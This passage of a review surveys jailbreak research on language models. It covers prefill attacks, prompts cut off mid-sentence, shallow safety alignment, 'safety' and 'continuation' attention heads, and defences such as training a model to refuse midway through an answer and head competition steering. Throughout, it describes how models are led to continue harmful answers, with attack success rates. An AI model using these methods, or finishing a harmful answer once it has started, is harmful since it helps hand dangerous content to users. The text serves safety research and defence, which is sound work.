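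*Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (Kim, Park and Choi, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. It compares complete harmful questions with versions that stop mid-sentence, so that the model has to finish the sentence before it can begin a new one. The study used 210 questions and open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. In one comparison, attacks succeeded 26.4 per cent of the time with complete questions and 38.4 per cent with incomplete ones. Under most stricter definitions of a harmful answer, the gap was still about 8 to 13 points.

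Refusals to the incomplete prompts mostly came after the sentence had ended. They came even later when the researchers added an instruction that discouraged the model from ending its sentence, but that instruction also called for a longer response, which could delay refusal by itself.

Kim and colleagues ran a better test by changing activity inside two small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. They identified "termination neurons", whose activity correlated with sentence-ending punctuation. Doubling these neurons' activity led to more immediate refusals and fewer harmful answers. At four times the normal level, refusals became less common and the models produced unrelated text. Amplifying neurons associated with continuing a response increased the share of harmful answers. Sentence endings therefore seem to influence refusal in these models, within a limited range.

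The effect varied by model. It was negligible for Llama-3.1-8B in its normal chat format, where the attack success rate was 18.2 per cent for incomplete prompts and 16.7 per cent for complete ones. For Qwen3-4B, the rates were 65.5 and 42.4 per cent. Prompts that broke off on words signalling a correction or a hypothetical case made the models safer than complete questions did. This fits the idea that coherence matters more than punctuation, since a refusal follows naturally from a word that signals a correction. Such words also help outside jailbreaks. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that adding "Wait" after a model's own error often prompted it to correct the error, while "But" and "However" worked less well.

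The end of a sentence is not enough to make a model refuse. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) started models partway through long harmful answers and checked the next 50 tokens for a refusal. After 500 tokens, which would normally include many full stops, Gemma 2 9B refused at most 1.3 per cent of the time on any test set. Most well-trained models refused again when the researchers inserted the template tokens that normally come just before an answer. Those tokens also carried a much clearer internal signal of harm than a line break did.

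Training may also explain why some delimiters help. Models learn to refuse at the start of an answer, so the tokens that mark this position may prompt refusal regardless of grammar. A full stop could work similarly if the refusals in a model's training usually began with a new sentence. The experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku do not distinguish this learned association from a grammatical constraint.

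## The same conflict in other models, and attempts to fix it

Lindsey and colleagues compare the second half of the bomb jailbreak, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku kept answering after it had largely recognised the request, to a prefill attack. In both cases the model tends to continue a harmful answer that has already begun, although Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote its own opening instead of having one supplied by the attacker. Anyone running an open model can prefill its answers. Prefills are convenient for research because the experimenter can choose how far into a harmful answer the model starts.

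### Alignment a few tokens deep

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) give an influential explanation of why prefills work. They call safety training "shallow" if it mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that token. In an extreme case, training could reduce the first factor to zero and leave the second at 1. The model would then never start the harmful answer itself, but would always complete it if something else, such as a prefill, supplied the first token.

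To see how much an answer's opening words matter, the researchers gave 330 harmful instructions to base models. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers 68.6 per cent of the time, but only 2.1 per cent when they started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". A model without safety training can therefore look safe because it tends to continue what is already written. The same tendency kept Claude 3.5 Haiku refusing a harmless question about detecting bombs.

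They then measured where safety training had changed the models. For each position *k* in a harmful answer *y* to a request *x*, they calculated

D_KL( π_aligned(· | *x*, *y*_<*k*) ‖ π_base(· | *x*, *y*_<*k*) )

Here π stands for a model's probabilities for the next token, given the request and the answer so far. The quantity, the KL divergence, is zero when the trained and base models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions differ more. In both the Llama and Gemma models, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

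Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never answered these requests without a prefill. When its response was prefilled with five tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate was 42.1 per cent. With 40 tokens it was 57.0 per cent, so the first five accounted for most of the increase.

Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. People who write example answers have no reason to write one that begins harmfully and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model gets feedback on its own answers, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it produces hardly any half-finished harmful answers to penalise.

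Claude 3.5 Haiku does not fit the extreme version of this account, because its delayed refusal shows that safety training affected more than the opening of its response.

### Training a model to stop midway

Qi and colleagues tested a remedy: training on the missing examples. Each example consists of a harmful request, the first *k* tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. In half of the cases *k* was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and in the other half it was a random number from 1 to 100. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 such examples, mixed with harmless requests and the model's original answers to them to preserve its usefulness.

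The attack success rate after a 40-token prefill fell from 57.0 to 4.5 per cent. Two attacks that do not use prefills also became less effective. On one test set, the success rate for automatically generated gibberish suffixes fell from 65.6 to 19.0 per cent. The model's score on a test of general helpfulness dropped only from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent. However, the longest prefill tested was well within the 100 tokens covered by training. The model also remained vulnerable to attackers who could fine-tune it on harmful data.

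These training examples are relevant to the pressure for coherence because they cut the harmful answer at a random token, so the refusal often begins in the middle of a sentence. Qi and colleagues point out that the resulting text is not coherent. If a few hundred such examples greatly reduce harmful continuations, then training can outweigh the pressure to continue. However, the attack success rate does not measure where the retrained model stopped, so the model may still have finished some sentences before refusing.

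These scores are now mainly of historical interest, since the models date from 2023 and early 2024. Later work has tried several other ways of making refusal last further into an answer:

- *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains a model in stages and compares the result with standard preference optimisation. Averaged over three models, its measure of how strongly training suppressed unsafe text at tokens 20 to 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0.
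- *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method developed against jailbreaks in the prompt, which also reduced average prefill success from 49.6 to 21.7 per cent across five models. The average hides a wide spread. Three of the models stayed at or below 5.5 per cent, so the other two must have averaged at least 46 per cent. The paper concedes that some models may still need training aimed specifically at prefills.
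- *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) trains a model to draft an answer and check it for safety before replying. Adding a prefill to several other jailbreaks reduced its average safety score by only 3.68 per cent. But the planted text announced that the model would plan an answer and verify its safety, which is a much milder opening than the start of a harmful answer.

Developers can also remove the feature that makes prefilling easy. In 2024 Anthropic let customers write the start of Claude's answers to steer it. Claude 4.6 and later models do not accept prefilled answers, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a changelog from the software vendor Agno. This removes an easy method of attack, but it does not stop a model from writing a harmful opening itself, as in the bomb jailbreak.

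Susceptibility to prefills has not disappeared either. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on how it tested the model, Anthropic said that Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 by most alignment measures but was slightly more susceptible to prefills.

### What a planted opening does inside the model

If models can often recognise harm without refusing, a prefill is a good way to study the gap, because it leaves the request unchanged. Kwon tested this on several small open models. Starting Qwen2.5-1.5B's reply with a short affirmative phrase cut its refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from 100 to 3 per cent. A classifier applied to the model's internal state at the end of the prompt gave the requests it now answered an average harm score of 0.975, against 0.966 for the same set when the model refused. The prefill comes after that point and cannot change the state there, so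 part of this result is guaranteed. Kwon also shows that the model had represented these requests as clearly harmful and still answered them.

Kwon then blocked the early part of the model's answer from attending to the planted opening. Refusal rose from 3 to 24 per cent, compared with 1 per cent in a control that blocked an equal amount of attention to other text. In the base model, which had never learned to refuse, the same block reduced harmful content from 64 to 25 per cent, while the control left it at 64. The opening's influence therefore seems to come largely from ordinary text prediction. Safety training mostly affects what the model does once that influence weakens.

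Longer and more definite openings were harder to overcome. Adding a harm signal to the model's internal state restored refusal 86 per cent of the time after a one-word opening, but only 6 to 12 per cent after an opening that promised detailed instructions. This resembles Claude 3.5 Haiku's behaviour after it had named an ingredient, though the two experiments measure different things. Kwon ran most of the detailed tests on one model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

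Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, tracked the harm and refusal signals through the prefill. Both weakened with each additional token. By the end of the prefill, the refusal signal had typically fallen to its level on harmless requests, while the harm signal was still detectably above its own harmless level. As the model began writing, the refusal signal recovered more strongly in failed attacks than in successful ones.

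Yang and colleagues' defence records both signals just before the answer starts, when the model has read the request but none of the attacker's opening. It uses the larger of the two to set a target for refusal. If the refusal signal later falls below the target, the method adds back the missing amount. It changes nothing if neither signal was high at the start. They report substantially fewer successful attacks in four open models, with little change on harmless requests or reasoning problems. The method needs no retraining, but it needs access to the model's internal activity while the model writes.

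### Safety heads and continuation heads

In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the individual attention heads behind this conflict in two open models, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used a prefill that promised instructions and stopped partway through a sentence. The models usually refused when the same words came at the end of the user's message. The attack succeeded much more often when the words came after the marker that ends the user's message, as the start of the model's answer.

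The researchers swapped the activity of one head at a time between these two versions and measured how much the model's output changed. A few heads had a large effect. They then switched off each of the ten most influential heads during the jailbreak. They called a head a safety head if attacks succeeded more often without it, and a continuation head if attacks succeeded less often.

They checked these labels by multiplying the output of selected heads by five. On the AdvBench test set, the attack success rate for LLaMA was normally 16.0 per cent. Amplifying three safety heads reduced it to 4.4 per cent, and amplifying three continuation heads raised it to 64.2 per cent. The pattern was the same on two other test sets.

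Switching the heads off had smaller effects. Without the three safety heads, the rate on AdvBench rose from 16.0 to 34.0 per cent. Without the three continuation heads, it fell from 16.0 to 11.2 per cent, compared with 15.6 per cent when random heads were removed. So amplifying the continuation heads can strongly promote harmful answers, but at normal strength these three account for only a modest part of the jailbreak's success.

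Safety heads also seem to have different functions in the two models. Deng and colleagues asked each model to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether a request was harmful, and varied the strength of the safety heads. LLaMA normally identified 89.0 per cent of harmful requests. This fell to 51.5 per cent without the safety heads and rose to 96.2 per cent when they were amplified fivefold, which suggests that the heads help LLaMA recognise harm.

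In Qwen, removing the safety heads left the score unchanged at 97.1 per cent, while amplifying them fivefold cut it to 44.6 per cent. The researchers conclude that these heads mainly produce refusals, and that amplifying them pushes the model towards "No" even where "Yes" is correct. The unchanged score is good evidence that Qwen does not need these heads to recognise harm. The drop is harder to interpret, because amplifying the heads this much could also disrupt the model's answers in other ways.

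The study gives a more concrete account of a competition between continuing and refusing than exists for Claude 3.5 Haiku, where nobody identified the attention heads involved. But it provides little evidence about grammar. Deng and colleagues define continuation heads by their effect on attack success, and they did not test whether these heads respond to unfinished sentences or help to complete harmless ones. A head that made the model more obedient in general would also meet their definition.

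Their published examples count against a strict grammatical explanation. In one, LLaMA continued the planted sentence with "it's important to understand that" and went on to call the request unethical. This refusal fitted the grammar of the unfinished sentence but did not give the promised instructions.

The researchers also stopped every answer after 32 tokens, reasoning that a model usually starts to refuse or comply early. A model that gave some harmful detail and then refused at the end of a long sentence could count as jailbroken, so the study cannot show whether amplifying continuation heads prevents refusal or only delays it. Both models are also small and old, released in 2023 and 2024, and current models may not have the same division between heads.

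### Steering one group of heads against the other

The remedy that Deng and colleagues propose, head competition steering (HCS), uses both groups of heads at once. At each step, HCS adjusts the score that the model gives every possible next token:

*z*_HCS = *z*_base + α(*z*_safety − *z*_cont)

The first term, *z*_base, holds the model's ordinary scores, which keep the text close to what it would normally write. The model computes *z*_safety from the same text with its safety heads amplified threefold, and *z*_cont with its continuation heads amplified threefold instead. Subtracting *z*_cont from *z*_safety shows which tokens the safety heads favour more than the continuation heads do. HCS multiplies this difference by α and adds the result to the ordinary score. If "I" scores two points higher with amplified safety heads than with amplified continuation heads, and α is 2, HCS adds four points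 to the ordinary score for "I". The software then picks the token with the highest total.

This takes three runs of the model for every token. To reduce that to one, the researchers used distillation, which trains one model to imitate another. They collected the steered model's answers to AdvBench requests and trained a copy of the original model to match the steered model's probabilities at every token of those answers.

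The table gives the results for Qwen. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Attack success, JailbreakBench | Attack success, MaliciousInstruct | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36% | 68% | 74.1 | 72.5 |
| Ordinary safety fine-tuning | 18% | 11% | 70.6 | 59.2 |
| Steering with random heads | 30% | 67% | 74.0 | 65.1 |
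| HCS | 9% | 7% | 71.8 | 61.6 |
| Distilled from HCS | 8% | 5% | 74.1 | 71.9 |

HCS made Qwen much safer but noticeably worse at following instructions. Distillation kept the safety gain and restored nearly all of the lost instruction-following ability. In LLaMA, the distilled version cut attack success from 26 to 9 per cent on JailbreakBench and from 58 to 12 per cent on MaliciousInstruct, with both general scores almost unchanged. Deng and colleagues suspect that the distilled model learned the general preference for safety without the distortions caused by altering the model at every step.

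The comparison with random heads shows that the choice of heads matters and that the formula alone achieves little. The exact figures for HCS probably overstate its benefit somewhat, since the researchers chose α using the same two test sets. They tested only this one kind of jailbreak and do not report how often the steered or distilled models refuse harmless requests.

### One mechanism or many

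A remedy like this is more likely to work against other jailbreaks if they share a mechanism. Two studies of open models reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether they do.

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, collected 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests, and tested seven models. For each type that worked, they compared the model's internal state at the end of a request with and without the jailbreak, and averaged the difference over 282 requests. This average is the "jailbreak vector" for that type.

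They then subtracted each vector while the model processed jailbreaks that had previously succeeded, including those of other types. In the four models that were easiest to jailbreak, average attack success fell from 100 per cent to between 0 and 14 per cent, depending on the vector and the model. Random vectors of the same size left it at 57 to 71 per cent. Even the vector from gibberish suffixes stopped jailbreaks written in ordinary language.

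A possible common factor is that jailbreaks make requests look less harmful to the model. Most of the vectors pointed away from the model's harmfulness direction. Removing this component made the vectors much less effective at preventing jailbreaks in three of the four models. Attack success rose to between 30 and 48 per cent in those three and barely changed in the fourth. Ball and colleagues conclude that reducing perceived harmfulness is a central shared mechanism but not the only one. The jailbreaks that reduced it most were not the most successful.

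Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, used 10,800 jailbreak attempts, covering 35 attack methods, on five models. They trained classifiers, known as probes, to predict from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt whether an attempt would succeed. On attack methods included in their training data, the probes were at least 70 per cent accurate, and above 80 per cent in three of the models.

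The researchers then left one method out of the training data and tested the probes on it, repeating this for each of the ten most successful methods. Average accuracy ranged from 41 to 79 per cent, depending on the model and the type of probe, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They take this as evidence that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt.

They also used the probes to change the models' behaviour on 100 plain harmful requests. Without intervention, the models complied with 21.0 per cent on average. A linear probe, which uses a single direction in the model's internal state, reduced this to 15.2 per cent. A small neural network, which can detect more complicated patterns, reduced it to 4.8 per cent. This suggests that the relevant information is partly non-linear and that a single vector like those in the other study would capture only some of it.

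The two sets of results are compatible because the studies tested different things. Ball and colleagues compared requests with and without a jailbreak, and tested whether reversing the typical change restored refusal. Kirch and colleagues compared successful jailbreaks with failed ones, and tested whether the same signs predicted success across methods. Many attacks could weaken the model's harm signal by different routes. Strengthening the signal would then stop most of them, even though a probe trained on one route would miss another.

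The stronger interpretations do conflict. Kirch and colleagues suggest that attacks rely on entirely separate features, which is hard to reconcile with the transfer between vectors, and they acknowledge that universal features may exist that their probes could not detect. However, stopping an attack by subtracting a jailbreak vector does not show how the attack worked. The subtraction usually pushes the model towards treating the request as harmful, which might trigger refusal whatever caused the original failure. Running both tests on the same attacks and models would help, but only one model, Llama 3.2 3B, appears in both studies.

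Both studies also built their vectors and probes from the model's state at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. Their disagreement is therefore mainly about how jailbreaks get a model to start answering. It leaves open whether the model has the same difficulty stopping an answer it has begun under different jailbreaks.
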